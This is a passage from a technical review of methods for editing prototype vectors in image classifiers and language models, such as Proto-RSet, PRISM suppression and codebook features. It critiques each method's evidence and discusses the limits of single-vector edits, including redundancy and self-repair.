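| Procedure | Computing time in minutes | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Set output weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
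| Refit the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Proto-RSet was about 45 times as fast as ProtoPDebug, and its accuracy varied much less between participants. Its advantage over refitting the last layer is smaller. Both methods lost about half a percentage point of accuracy, and the 8.4 minutes for refitting is short compared with the 33.6 minutes that participants took on average to produce a corrected model. The main benefit of Proto-RSet is that users can see and react to the new model after each removal.

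The participants probably removed many useful prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues had identified only 27 of the 1,509 prototypes as clearly focused on squares, a third as many as the average participant removed. This may explain why setting the weights to zero led to a loss of 6.4 points here but only 0.8 in the experiment by Gerstenberger and colleagues, who masked about 200 prototypes.

Neither Proto-RSet nor refitting improved accuracy on the test photographs, which contained no squares. If the squares' influence had been causing errors on those photographs, removing it should have raised accuracy. So the study shows that people can quickly remove many prototypes with little loss of accuracy, but not that the classifier became better at recognising birds.

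Donnelly and colleagues also inspected the models built from the choices of one participant who had found all 27 clear cases. Using a looser definition, they still found 7 prototypes that focused on squares with Proto-RSet and 21 with ProtoPDebug. They report these as 0.5% and 6.3% of the prototypes in use, which exaggerates the gap because the ProtoPDebug model used only about 330 prototypes and the Proto-RSet model about 1,400. The participant could have removed the seven left with Proto-RSet by marking them. ProtoPDebug does not guarantee removal, because its penalties only make the network less likely to use a forbidden patch.

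### When the program refuses a removal

It can be hard to interpret a report from Proto-RSet that a prototype cannot be removed. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to remove ten of the 21 prototypes in a skin lesion classifier because they duplicated others or did not focus on the lesion. Proto-RSet removed nine of them, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%, but it reported that the tenth could not be removed. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

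They treat this as a case in which the program correctly prevented an unreasonable change. The fall in accuracy shows that the classifier depended on the prototype, but not that the prototype represented anything medically relevant. If the test images shared a misleading cue with the training images, removing that cue would lower accuracy too. Proto-RSet judges a removal by the training loss, so it could refuse to remove the cues that bias the classifier most.

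Whether a prototype could be removed also depended on which other prototypes were available. After Donnelly and colleagues added 25 random training patches as prototypes, they removed all ten original targets. Nine of the new prototypes focused mainly on the background, so they removed those too. The final classifier had 27 prototypes and the same accuracy as the original.

### Checking that the cue has gone

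After removing the feeder prototype, an editor should first test the classifier on altered photographs. They can paste a feeder into photographs of other species and measure how much the hummingbird logit rises. They can also replace the feeder in hummingbird photographs with foliage and measure how much the logit falls. As a control, they can paste in or replace an object of the same size that isn't associated with any species. If the feeder still has a larger effect than the control object, the classifier still uses the feeder as a cue.

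The next step is to find out whether another prototype now responds to feeders. Before removing the old prototype, the editor should save its scores on all the training photographs. Any prototype with a similar pattern of scores may represent the same cue, even if its vector is far away. Rymarczyk and colleagues used a measure of this kind to find prototypes to merge:

similarity = 1 / Σ (difference between the two scores)²

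The sum runs over the training photographs. This measure would miss two prototypes that respond to the same cue at different strengths, so it helps to calculate the correlation between their scores as well. The editor should inspect the closest matches and every prototype whose output weight has risen since the removal. Retraining also moves the vectors, so the editor should check all the prototypes again afterwards. Bontempelli and colleagues and Gerstenberger and colleagues both found new unwanted prototypes after correcting the first ones.

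A program can do part of this inspection if it has outlines of the birds. Schlinge and colleagues calculate background overlap, the share of a prototype's highlighted region that lies outside the object. They average it over the five most active prototypes in each photograph, so one remaining feeder prototype would hardly change the result. Calculating each prototype's overlap with feeders separately would be more sensitive, but someone would have to outline the feeders.

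Finally, the editor should measure accuracy separately for hummingbirds with feeders, hummingbirds without them, and other species at feeders. Accuracy on the first group may fall, because the classifier has lost a cue that usually led to the correct answer for those images. If the old prototype was causing mistakes, accuracy on at least one of the other groups should rise. Overall accuracy could stay the same because these changes cancel out or because another prototype now responds to feeders.

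## Suppressing and boosting prototypes in language models

Overwriting a PRISM prototype has no effect if the model recomputes the residual. Ley and colleagues instead correct the logits at each token while the model is writing, and they can do this for a whole group of prototypes at once:

new logits = original logits + α Σ a Wp

The sum is over the chosen prototypes, where a is a prototype's activation and Wp is its vocabulary signature. The strength α is positive to boost the prototypes and negative to suppress them.

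### What the strength does

If an active prototype contributes c to a word's logit, it contributes (1 + α)c after the change. Suppose it originally contributes 2 to the logit of a word with a probability of 50%. The table shows how that probability changes at the strengths that Ley and colleagues tried, if all other logits stay the same.

| Strength α | New contribution | New probability |
|---|---|---|
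| 0 | 2 | 50% |
| −1 | 0 | 12% |
| −2 | −2 | 1.8% |
| −5 | −8 | 0.005% |
| −20 | −38 | practically 0 |

The main experiment used −5, which reverses the contribution and makes it four times as large. A value of −1 would be enough to cancel it.

The reversal also raises the odds of words that the prototype made less likely. If the prototype lowered a word's logit by 0.5, a strength of −5 would raise it by 2 instead. This change of 2.5 would multiply the word's odds by about 12.

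When Ley and colleagues boost a group, they use only the activations in the top k, but when they suppress one, they also count inactive prototypes with a positive similarity to the hidden state. If 20 inactive prototypes in the group each have a similarity of only 0.02 and a score of 3 for some word, a strength of −5 lowers the word's logit by 5 × 20 × 0.02 × 3 = 6. This divides the word's odds by about 400, although these prototypes contributed nothing to the original prediction. *PRISM* (Ley and Adebayo, 2025), an earlier demonstration, changed only the contributions of active prototypes for both boosting and suppressing. This avoids the problem, and a strength of −1 removes exactly what the group contributed.

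Boosting can also take a prototype outside its normal range. Ley and colleagues boost a single prototype by raising its activation until its contribution to its highest-scoring token equals the highest logit in the original prediction. One prototype gives "cancer" a score of 4.43. If the highest logit were 10, its activation would have to be about 2.3, but the activation is normally a cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1. With this prototype boosted, the model wrote about a study of smoking and cancer. Boosting was bound to make the word "cancer" more likely, so we learn little from its appearance. The surrounding text also fits the word, which is more interesting, but Ley and colleagues give only one boosted passage for each of three prototypes and no unboosted versions for comparison.

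### Suppressing sexual content

To find prototypes associated with sexual content, Ley and colleagues searched the top tokens of each vocabulary signature for words on a list. They selected 86 of the 16,384 prototypes (0.52%). They then generated 50,000 pairs of texts from prompts designed to elicit explicit content. In each pair, one text was generated with no intervention and the other with all 86 prototypes suppressed at a strength of −5.

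Mistral-Small-24B, a language model, scored each text from 0 to 2 for sexual content and, separately, for writing quality. Suppression lowered the mean score for sexual content from 0.668 to 0.154 without changing any parameters of the model that generated the texts. The mean score for quality was 1.010 without suppression and 1.003 with it.

Most of the reduction came from texts that were not explicit to begin with. The judge gave a score of 2 for a concrete sexual situation or an explicit depiction. It gave a score of 1 for restrained text about sexuality, including mild innuendo and clinical, survey and policy discussion. The next table shows the results for each group.

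| Score without suppression | Number of texts | Scored 0 with suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,170 | 15,110 (88%) |
| 1 | 32,275 | 26,754 (83%) |
| 2 | 555 | 475 (86%) |

Only 555 of the 50,000 original texts scored 2, so the experiment mainly shows that suppression turns restrained text about sexuality into text about something else. The editor may want this when the original is innuendo, but the score also improves when the edit removes legitimate text, such as a clinical discussion of contraception. The published figures do not separate the two cases.

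Ley and colleagues also report that on the 555 hardest cases, the mean score fell from 2 to 0.144. This overstates the effect, because they selected these cases for their high scores. Generating the same texts again without suppression would probably have lowered the mean too, since explicit output was rare and the model samples its words at random. With suppression, the mean for these cases was close to the mean for all texts, 0.154. The percentages in the table are also similar in all three rows, so the original text's score is a poor predictor of what the model writes under suppression. The drop from 0.668 to 0.154 over all pairs is a better estimate of the effect.

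The quality scores can only rule out the possibility that the edit made the text much worse. A score of 1 means that a text is understandable but has problems such as awkward phrasing or sudden jumps, so the model was already writing fairly poorly before the edit. The judge also did not score whether the text followed from its prompt. In one example, the model under suppression continued a prompt about explicit sexual content with a confused passage about cameras and portrait mode, which scored 1 for quality, the same as the original. The judge could detect severe damage, since quality scores fell substantially at a strength of −20, where sexual content almost disappeared.

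Neither the main experiment nor the appendix tests whether suppression harms legitimate text on related subjects. There is reason to expect some harm, because Ley and colleagues acknowledge that their word list matched prototypes for general language about gender and demographics. One of the 86 prototypes is labelled "Explorations of gender and sexuality", and its top tokens include "woman", "girl", "female" and "transgender". At a strength of −5, the model might avoid these words in a history of women's suffrage. An editor could check by measuring perplexity on texts about sexual health, pregnancy and gender, with and without suppression.

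Two other comparisons are missing. Suppressing 86 unrelated prototypes at the same strength would show how much any intervention of this size disrupts the text. Lowering the logits of the listed words directly by a fixed amount would show whether the prototypes are useful at all. Ley and colleagues emphasise that they do not ban words, and the penalty does depend on the context. But the result might resemble a ban more than they suggest, because they chose the prototypes by their vocabulary and also applied the penalty where those prototypes were inactive.

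Ley and colleagues also cite a similar experiment by Guide Labs, the company that helped develop PRISM. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the rate of harmful output on a standard safety test fell from 80% to 29%. This suggests that the approach can also reduce harmful output in a larger model.

### Learning the strengths from examples

Ley and colleagues also trained a small program, called a controller, to set a weight for each prototype instead of one strength for a whole group. They tested it on multiple-choice questions. PRISM normally scores each answer by the likelihood it assigns to the text. The controller adds a correction to this score, which is a weighted sum of the activations of the prototypes active for that answer, their contributions to the answer's logits, or both. They fitted separate weights for each task on its training questions and left the language model, the prototypes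 and the output matrix unchanged.

For comparison, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the final hidden states of the same model and fitted a controller to its features in the same way. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

| Task | PRISM | With prototype controller | With autoencoder controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 41.86% | 43.24% | 43.37% |
| OpenBookQA | 35.20% | 37.20% | 34.20% |
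| ARC Challenge | 30.38% | 31.50% | 29.44% |
| ARC Easy | 54.88% | 61.27% | 56.58% |
| Mean | 40.58% | 43.30% | 40.90% |

The prototype controller gained 2.72 percentage points on average, compared with 0.32 for the autoencoder. More than half of the total gain came from ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions. Without it, the average gain was 1.5 points. The average excludes tasks with only two possible answers because neither controller improved them consistently, so an average over all tasks would probably be lower.

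The comparison may also be unfair to the autoencoder. Ley and colleagues trained it on 10 million tokens, whereas the prototypes developed along with the model over 10 billion. The autoencoder had as many features as PRISM has prototypes, with the same number active at once, but longer training might have improved its features. The result is reasonable evidence that PRISM's prototypes contain information useful for these tasks, but weaker evidence that they contain more of it than a good autoencoder's features would.

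The advantage of the prototype controller is that an editor can see which prototypes changed an answer. In one OpenBookQA question, PRISM had to choose what an incandescent bulb produces more of than an LED bulb that gives similar light. It chose "white light". The controller suppressed a prototype that favours words such as "color", "tint" and "glare", and boosted two that favour words about electricity and heat. This changed the answer to "heat", which is correct. Ley and colleagues then searched the training text for passages that activate the boosted prototypes and found one explaining that incandescent bulbs turn much of their electricity into heat.

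That passage may make the correction look better reasoned than it was. The program retrieved the passage after the answer had changed, and the controller had no access to it. The controller also uses the same weights for every question in a task. In another published example, about animals that produce liquid from their skin, it boosted one of the same prototypes and changed the answer from "humidity" to "heat". It may have learned only that "heat" is often the right answer in this task. To test this, an editor could collect questions where "heat" is a tempting wrong answer and see whether the controller makes PRISM choose it more often.

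### Switching codes on

PRISM's prototypes act only at the end of the model. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) instead placed banks of learned vectors, called codes, inside the layers of existing transformers and trained the models further. Each bank belongs to one attention head or feed-forward network. The model compares that component's output with every code in the bank by cosine similarity, then replaces the output with the sum of the k most similar codes.

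Codes fit the definition of a prototype vector. Unlike PRISM, the model discards whatever the codes don't capture, so no residual can cancel an edit. Tamkin and colleagues steer the model by changing which codes are on, leaving the codes themselves and all other parameters as they were after training.

Tamkin and colleagues' clearest test used an artificial system with 100 states, each of which could lead to ten others. A small transformer learned to predict sequences of these states, and some codes in its feed-forward networks were active only for a particular state. They replaced the codes for one state with those for another and compared the model's predictions with those it normally makes for the new state. Across 500 random replacements, changing the codes in several layers made the predictions almost match those for the new state. Changing them in just one feed-forward layer had a much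 smaller effect.

This is stronger evidence than making a topic appear, because the new state determines which predictions should follow. But the readable codes made the model less accurate. Only 64% of the moves it generated were allowed by the system, compared with 97% for the same transformer without codes.

Tamkin and colleagues also steered a 410-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some passage and kept those that seemed to represent a topic. Each bank had eight active codes at a time. In one version, they replaced the least similar of the eight with a topic code, and in the other they replaced all eight with copies of it. They did this at every token, in each bank that had a code for the topic. The table shows how often the generated texts mentioned the topic.

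| Topic | No steering | One of eight replaced | All eight replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The topic often appeared many words into the text, at a point where it fit. However, these figures come from a simple word-based classifier, so they do not measure whether the writing remained good when all eight codes were the same. Before any steering, adding the codes also reduced next-token accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

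### Vectors calculated after training

Kayan and Zhang (2025) use the word "prototype" differently in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*. They ran an ordinary language model, LLaMA-3 8B, on each training question with and without the instruction "Let's think step by step". They subtracted one hidden state from the other, clustered the differences, and used the centre of each cluster as a prototype. The model never compares anything with these vectors in an ordinary run, so they are closer to steering vectors.

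For a new question, they project the hidden state h onto each prototype μ, which gives the part of h that lies along μ:

projection = (h·μ / μ·μ) μ

They add up the projections, multiply the sum by a chosen strength, and add the result to the hidden state at the first output token. This amplifies something already present in the hidden state, much as boosting in PRISM does, and changes no parameters. On a test of school mathematics, accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. Adding a single average vector instead raised it to 74%. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. Results on other kinds of task were mixed. With ordinary prompts, accuracy on a geometry task rose from 34.3% to 41.8%, but on four other tasks it changed by at most 1.5 points.

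Kayan and Zhang believe that the clusters capture different reasoning strategies, but the angles between the clusters' vectors were only 8 to 22 degrees, so the vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Unlike in the single-vector method, the size of the change in their method also depends on the question. That could explain the improvement even if all the clusters represent the same strategy. Projecting onto the single average vector would distinguish between the two explanations.

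They also found that rescaling every prototype to a length of 1 left accuracy unchanged, which they take as evidence that only a prototype's direction matters. The formula guarantees this result, because doubling μ doubles the last factor and halves the fraction in front of it, so their product stays the same.

A calculated vector can also be the starting point for a permanent change to a model. In *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, Kim and Do (2025) work with image classifiers trained on general images and then fine-tuned for a particular task. For each class, they average the final internal representations of its images before fine-tuning and again after it. The difference between the two averages is the class vector. Subtracting it should undo what the classifier learned about that class.

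They offer two ways to apply the chosen change. The first adds it to an image's representation while the classifier runs, but only if the representation is similar enough to the class average. This changes no parameters. The second retrains a few layers to produce the shifted representation.

When Kim and Do made a classifier of handwritten digits forget a class, accuracy on that class fell from 99.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 99.7%. Using a random vector instead left accuracy on that class at 99.9%, so the direction of the change mattered. Forgetting was less complete on photographs of textures, where accuracy fell from 73.5% to 13.5% on the forgotten class and from 82.3% to 78.1% on the others.

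### One prototype or a group

Suppose two active PRISM prototypes each contribute 2 to a word's logit. Bringing the total to zero by suppressing only one of them would take a strength of −2, which would also reverse that prototype's effect on every other word. Suppressing both at −1 brings the total to zero without reversing either prototype's effects. Editing a group therefore makes it possible to suppress each prototype less strongly, although Ley and colleagues used a group and a high strength together.

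The experiment with artificial states gives the best evidence that editing a group of vectors can succeed where editing a single one fails, because the predictions only changed almost completely when the codes in several layers were changed together. There is no equivalent evidence for PRISM, because Ley and colleagues did not compare suppressing the 86 prototypes with suppressing just a few.

Editing a group of prototypes makes side effects more likely, since each additional prototype may do something the editor did not intend. It also makes the result harder to interpret. If suppressing 86 prototypes removes sexual content, perhaps ten of them are responsible and the other 76 only damage related text. An editor can check this by restoring the prototypes in batches. If restoring a batch leaves the sexual content score low and improves perplexity on medical text, that batch did not need to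 be suppressed.

### A temporary change or a permanent one

Changing a contribution while the model runs is easy to undo, because setting the strength to zero restores the original logits exactly. It also lets the editor compare several strengths on the same prompts without making a new model each time. Someone could use the same PRISM model for a children's story generator and a medical reference tool, and suppress sexual content only in the story generator.

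Overwriting a single prototype is reversible too if the editor saves the old vector. But in a network like the Prototype Transformer, the new vector affects how the network processes every input until someone restores the old one, whereas a run-time change can depend on the user or the prompt.

A temporary change depends on the program running the model, so anyone who has PRISM's parameters can run it without the suppression. As a related reason for retraining layers, Kim and Do note that a change made at run time does not alter the classifier's own decision rules. A run-time change also requires extra calculations and a stored class average. A permanent change stays with the model when someone copies it, but retraining even a few layers can alter behaviour that the temporary change did not affect. It is therefore sensible to test the change at run time first, then make it permanent and run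 the same tests on both versions.

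## What an edit to one vector cannot show

Suppose an editor masks a prototype in a language model and the model becomes less likely to write "women". This result alone does not show that the prototype stores the concept of a woman. The change may have come from how the rest of the model reacted to the edit, or the edited model may no longer work in its usual way. An edit can also work at a place where the model does not store the concept. If nothing changes, the prototype may still matter. Most of the evidence for these limits comes from ordinary transformers, which researchers have studied far more than prototype networks.

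### Redundancy

In a hypothetical model, prototypes A and B both respond to text about women, and each supplies one unit of evidence to a later feed-forward network. That network adds 4 to the logit of "women" if it receives at least one unit, and nothing otherwise. Without this increase, "women" would have a probability of 50%.

| Edit | Units of evidence | Added to the logit | Probability of "women" |
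|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 98% |
| Mask A | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Mask B | 1 | 4 | 98% |
| Mask both | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Suppose either of two prototypes, A and B, is enough to produce the whole bonus. An editor who masks them one at a time sees no effect and may dismiss both, although masking them together removes the bonus. If the editor instead leaves A masked and then masks B, the bonus disappears only at the second step, so B seems responsible for all of it.

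The example uses a sharp threshold, but real networks usually respond more smoothly, so a single edit will often have some effect. In ProtoPNet, and in PRISM with the residual held fixed, the contributions add up, so masking one of two similar prototypes lowers the logit by that prototype's full contribution, even if the predicted class or word stays the same. Measuring logits is enough to reveal this redundancy. In the Prototype Transformer, later layers can combine the channels non-additively, so the editor also needs to mask prototypes jointly. Prototypes whose activations rise and fall together on the same text are good candidates for a joint edit.

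### Self-repair

In the example, B supplies the same evidence whether or not A is present. In other cases, the rest of the model changes what it contributes after an edit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model by measuring each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much replacing the layer's output changes that logit when all later layers respond to the replacement.

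For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because the replacement also deprives later layers of information. In two examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more. Some later feed-forward networks that normally lowered the preferred token's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a prototype edit triggered the same response, removing a contribution of 1 would lower the logit by only 0.3.

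McGrath and colleagues ablated whole attention layers on prompts about facts, which is a much larger intervention than masking one of 32 prototypes. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads on general text. They still found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the right token better without the head. Dividing every measured effect by a fixed number therefore can't correct for self-repair.

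Some of this repair is only a matter of scale. Before calculating the logits, a transformer rescales its final hidden state to a standard size. If an edit makes the hidden state smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda give the resulting change, where S is the original size and S′ the size after the edit:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution

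If the original logit is 10, the edit removes a contribution of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The Prototype Transformer inherits this kind of rescaling from LLaMA-3, so rescaling could also offset part of an edit to its prototypes.

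A related process occurs in unedited models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, many layers partly reverse what the previous layer has just added. When the researchers multiplied a layer's contribution by factors between 0 and 2, the next layer's correction grew roughly in proportion. The next layer removed about one unit for every unit added along many of the directions in which the earlier layer had contributed most, but strengthened the contribution along others.

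If a prototype writes mainly in a direction that the next layer cancels completely, masking it will not change the output. This shows that the prototype has little influence on the output, but it may still respond to the concept.

The Prototype Transformer may not have this correction process. Patrawala and colleagues did not find it in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They suggest this may be because those models use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Yordanov and colleagues trained the Prototype Transformer with dropout too. The process also appeared late in one model that Patrawala and colleagues followed through training. It was still not clearly visible after what works out to about 120 billion tokens, whereas the larger Prototype Transformer was probably trained on about 2.4 billion, counting repeats.

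An editor can check for self-repair by recording what every later layer adds in the unedited model, then masking the prototype and replaying those contributions. If the logit falls by 1 with the replay but only 0.3 without it, the later layers have compensated for most of the edit. If it falls by more without the replay, those layers depended on information from the prototype's channel. This test would not detect the redundancy between A and B, because the feed-forward network adds the same 4 points whether or not A is masked.

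ProtoPNet has no later layers that could compensate for an edit, although refitting its last layer can have a similar effect. When prototype 414 was removed and the last layer was refitted, the weight on prototype 415 roughly doubled. In PRISM, recomputing the residual amounts to complete self-repair.

### Interaction between prototypes

An edit's effect can also come mainly from other prototypes. In the Prototype Transformer, for example, overwriting one prototype changes the shares of the others. Masking a prototype after the softmax avoids this, but it doesn't show whether two prototypes influence each other.

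Yordanov and colleagues suggest that their prototypes for "male" and "female" inhibit or compete with each other. In one sentence, masking the write gate of the "male" prototype raised the probability of "women" by 17% of its original value. A simpler explanation is that the "male" channel only supports words such as "men". Masking it would lower the logits of those words, and since probabilities must add up to one, "women" would gain even if the two prototypes did not interact. For this to explain the whole rise, the words whose logits fell must have had at least 14.5% of the probability before the edit.

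An editor can separate the two explanations by comparing the logit of "women" with that of an unrelated word, such as "table". If the edit lowered only the logit of "men", the difference between the logits of "women" and "table" stays the same. If the edit raised the logit of "women", that difference should grow by about 0.16.

A pairwise edit gives more direct evidence. The interaction between two prototypes is the effect of masking both minus the sum of the effects of masking each alone. Suppose masking the "female" prototype lowers the logit of "women" by 0.4, and masking the "male" one raises it by 0.2. If they act independently, masking both should lower it by 0.2. If masking both lowers it by 0.4, the "male" prototype affects the logit only while the "female" one is active, as we would expect if it works by inhibiting the "female" prototype's contribution. In the redundancy example,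 neither edit has an effect alone but together they remove four points, so the interaction is −4.

A layer with 32 prototypes has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 pairs. Testing every pair takes 529 runs for each sentence, including the unedited model and the 32 single edits. The larger Prototype Transformer has 5,952 pairs within its 12 layers and 73,536 if the two prototypes can be in different layers. The computing time is manageable for a model this small, but false positives are a bigger problem. If no pair in a layer interacts and the editor tests all 496 at the usual 5% level, about 25 will look significant.

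Testing pairs also misses any effect that requires three prototypes, and each layer has 4,960 possible triples. It is more practical to pair the prototype of interest with each of the other 31, then confirm the strongest interactions on new sentences. Masking half the layer's prototypes and narrowing down would take fewer runs, but it could disrupt the model so badly that the results would mean little.

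### Unnatural states

Even a small edit can put a model in a state that it never reached in training. Rushing and Nanda show that the effect of ablating an attention head depends on what replaces its output. They ablated one head in three ways and looked at the tokens where it normally contributed most. The final hidden state became smaller on all of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with zeros, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on 90.66% when they used its output from other text. For another head, replacing the output with zeros could raise the logit of the right token even where the head had been supporting it. An editor who relied on that result would wrongly conclude that the head was working against that token.

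*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how editing a single direction in the hidden state can change the output in the expected way even though the model does not normally use that direction. This happens when the direction combines two parts, one that correlates with the concept but does not affect the output, and another that could affect the output but is normally inactive.

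For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 in sentences about women and −1 in sentences about men, but no later layer uses it. The second would raise the logit of "women", but it is always 0 on ordinary text. So the hidden states are (1, 0) for women and (−1, 0) for men. A researcher copies the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the sentence about women into the one about men. The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its component along the diagonal is (1, 1), so the edited state is (0, 1). The second number is now 1, which never happens on ordinary text, and it makes "women" more likely.

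Copying either number alone would have no effect, because nothing uses the first and the second is 0 in both sentences. The edit along the diagonal direction activates an unused pathway, which makes that direction seem to carry information about gender that the model uses.

The unused pathway may be a real part of the model, but an edit that works through it does not show how the model handles gender in ordinary text. Such an edit is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model, provided the side effects are acceptable.

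This problem is probably less serious when someone overwrites a prototype in the Prototype Transformer. The new vector changes how the layer mixes the tokens' value vectors, but the result is still a weighted average of value vectors computed from real tokens. This limit doesn't apply when someone boosts a prototype's contribution.

A new prototype vector can work for the wrong reason. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 2 for every token. Raising the same entry of the prototype by 1 adds 2 to its score on every token before division by the temperature, so the channel takes a larger share of all text. Someone who replaced the prototype with a vector for "women" might attribute the effect to the concept when it came from this constant. Subtracting the average hidden state of ordinary text from the new vector, as in the chess example, removes the constant part.

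The editor can look for both problems by splitting the change into parts and applying each one alone. If no part has an effect alone but the combination does, the edit needs further checking. The editor can also record the hidden states on several thousand ordinary tokens and check whether the edited states fall within the usual range, in length and along the direction of the change.

### Where an edit works and where a concept is

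Even a clean, successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores something. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared where facts seemed to be stored with where edits worked, using 652 facts learned by a 6-billion-parameter language model. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject, which made the model much less likely to give the right answer. They then restored the original internal representation in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer, and repeated this at nine different layers.

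Edits generally did not work better where restoration had recovered more of the answer, as they should have if it were best to edit a fact where the model stores it. At layer 6, the default for this editing method, the correlation between recovery and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the restoration results raised this only to 94.8%.

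Edit success varied little at most layers, because the edits achieved on average over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last. This might have hidden a weak relationship, though Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods and other measures of success. The high success rate is the best reason for doubt, because if an edit works almost equally well at eight different layers, its success at one of them is not evidence that the fact is stored there.

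They also tried editing tasks that more closely resembled their method of locating facts. The restoration results were most clearly related to editing success when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about truthfulness. In a model with 1,024 attention heads, they selected the 16 whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a simple steering vector at these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like strong evidence that the selected heads were special.

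Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vectors with ones they trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. With these, random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the selected set, and about as well as training without restricting the heads. They also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 matched this performance. If those 24 are typical, about 200 of the model's 1,024 heads would each work equally well.

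A trained edit can add a behaviour that the location never had, so these results cast more doubt on inferring where a behaviour is stored from writing in a new vector than from masking an existing one. They also show that control edits can mislead, since the random heads seemed irrelevant only because the simple vectors were poorly suited to them. If someone trains a new prototype vector until a model writes more about women, a fair control is to train several other prototypes in the layer by the same amount. If those edits also make the model write more about women, the chosen prototype is not special.

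The difference between storing a concept and using it is especially clear in PRISM. Suppressing all its prototypes for "women" could make the model very unlikely to output that word, but the hidden state at that position would not change. Another program could still read any information about women in that state.

### Concepts spread over several prototypes

The claim that one vector stores one concept can also fail because concepts and prototypes do not correspond one to one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review by Sawant and Krejčí (2026), describes superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. Individual neurons then respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. Prototypes face a similar constraint, since the larger Prototype Transformer has only 384 of them to route every kind of text.

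Yordanov and colleagues argue that, in their design, training should favour channels that specialise, because a channel that handles several meanings averages them and blurs the differences. This is a reason to expect some specialisation, but with only 32 channels per layer, many concepts will still have to share channels.

Suppose "women" has a probability of 50% and four prototypes each add 0.5 to its logit. Masking one prototype lowers the probability to 38%, and masking all four lowers it to 12%. Masking all four lowers the logit by 2, which is the sum of the single effects, whereas in the redundancy example the joint effect was larger than the sum.

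The joint edit's effect is also easier to detect. If masking an unrelated prototype typically shifts the logit by about 0.4 in either direction, a single effect of 0.5 is 1.25 times the typical shift. Masking four unrelated prototypes together would typically shift it by about 0.8 if their effects are independent, so a joint effect of 2 is 2.5 times the typical shift.

The meaning of a result therefore depends on how the model has arranged the concept.

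| Arrangement | If a single edit has no effect | If a single edit has an effect |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype serves only this concept | The model probably does not need the concept in these contexts | The label may be right, if rival labels predict something else |
| Either of two prototypes is enough | The other prototype may be covering for it | The two are not fully interchangeable in these contexts |
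| Several prototypes each contribute a little | The effect may be too small to detect | The prototype contributes part of the concept |
| One prototype serves several concepts | These contexts may not involve the concept that the editor had in mind | The prototype contributes to this concept, and the edit probably affects others |

An editor does not know in advance how concepts are spread across prototypes. Editing several prototypes together can show whether they are redundant or make small contributions that add up. Text from the middle of a prototype's activation range can show whether that prototype also serves other concepts.

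### Testing a claim about one prototype

Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for claims about the internals of neural networks to be falsifiable and reproducible. For a claim such as "this prototype represents women", the first step is to write down a prediction that differs from what a rival label would imply, as with prototype 8630.

Yordanov and colleagues tested their "female" prototype on one of the sentences that had activated it most and six others written to resemble it, so it is hard to know whether the result applies more widely. Test sentences should instead come from a search by topic or keyword that ignores the prototype's activations. If an edit had no tendency in either direction, its effect would go in the predicted direction on at least 15 of 20 independent sentences only about 2% of the time. But a consistent direction shows only that the edit does something. Finding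 out whether this prototype is unusual requires making the same edit to many other prototypes.

Each prototype should get a single score, such as its average effect on the logit over all the test sentences. The p-value is then the chance that the prototype of interest would rank at least this high if it were no different from the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls with an effect at least as large) / (1 + number of controls)

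With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 20, or 5%, and it requires the prototype of interest to have a larger effect than every control. If one control matches that effect, the p-value rises to 10%.

| Number of controls | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 31 (the rest of the layer) | 3.1% |
| 99 | 1% |
| 383 (the rest of the model) | 0.26% |

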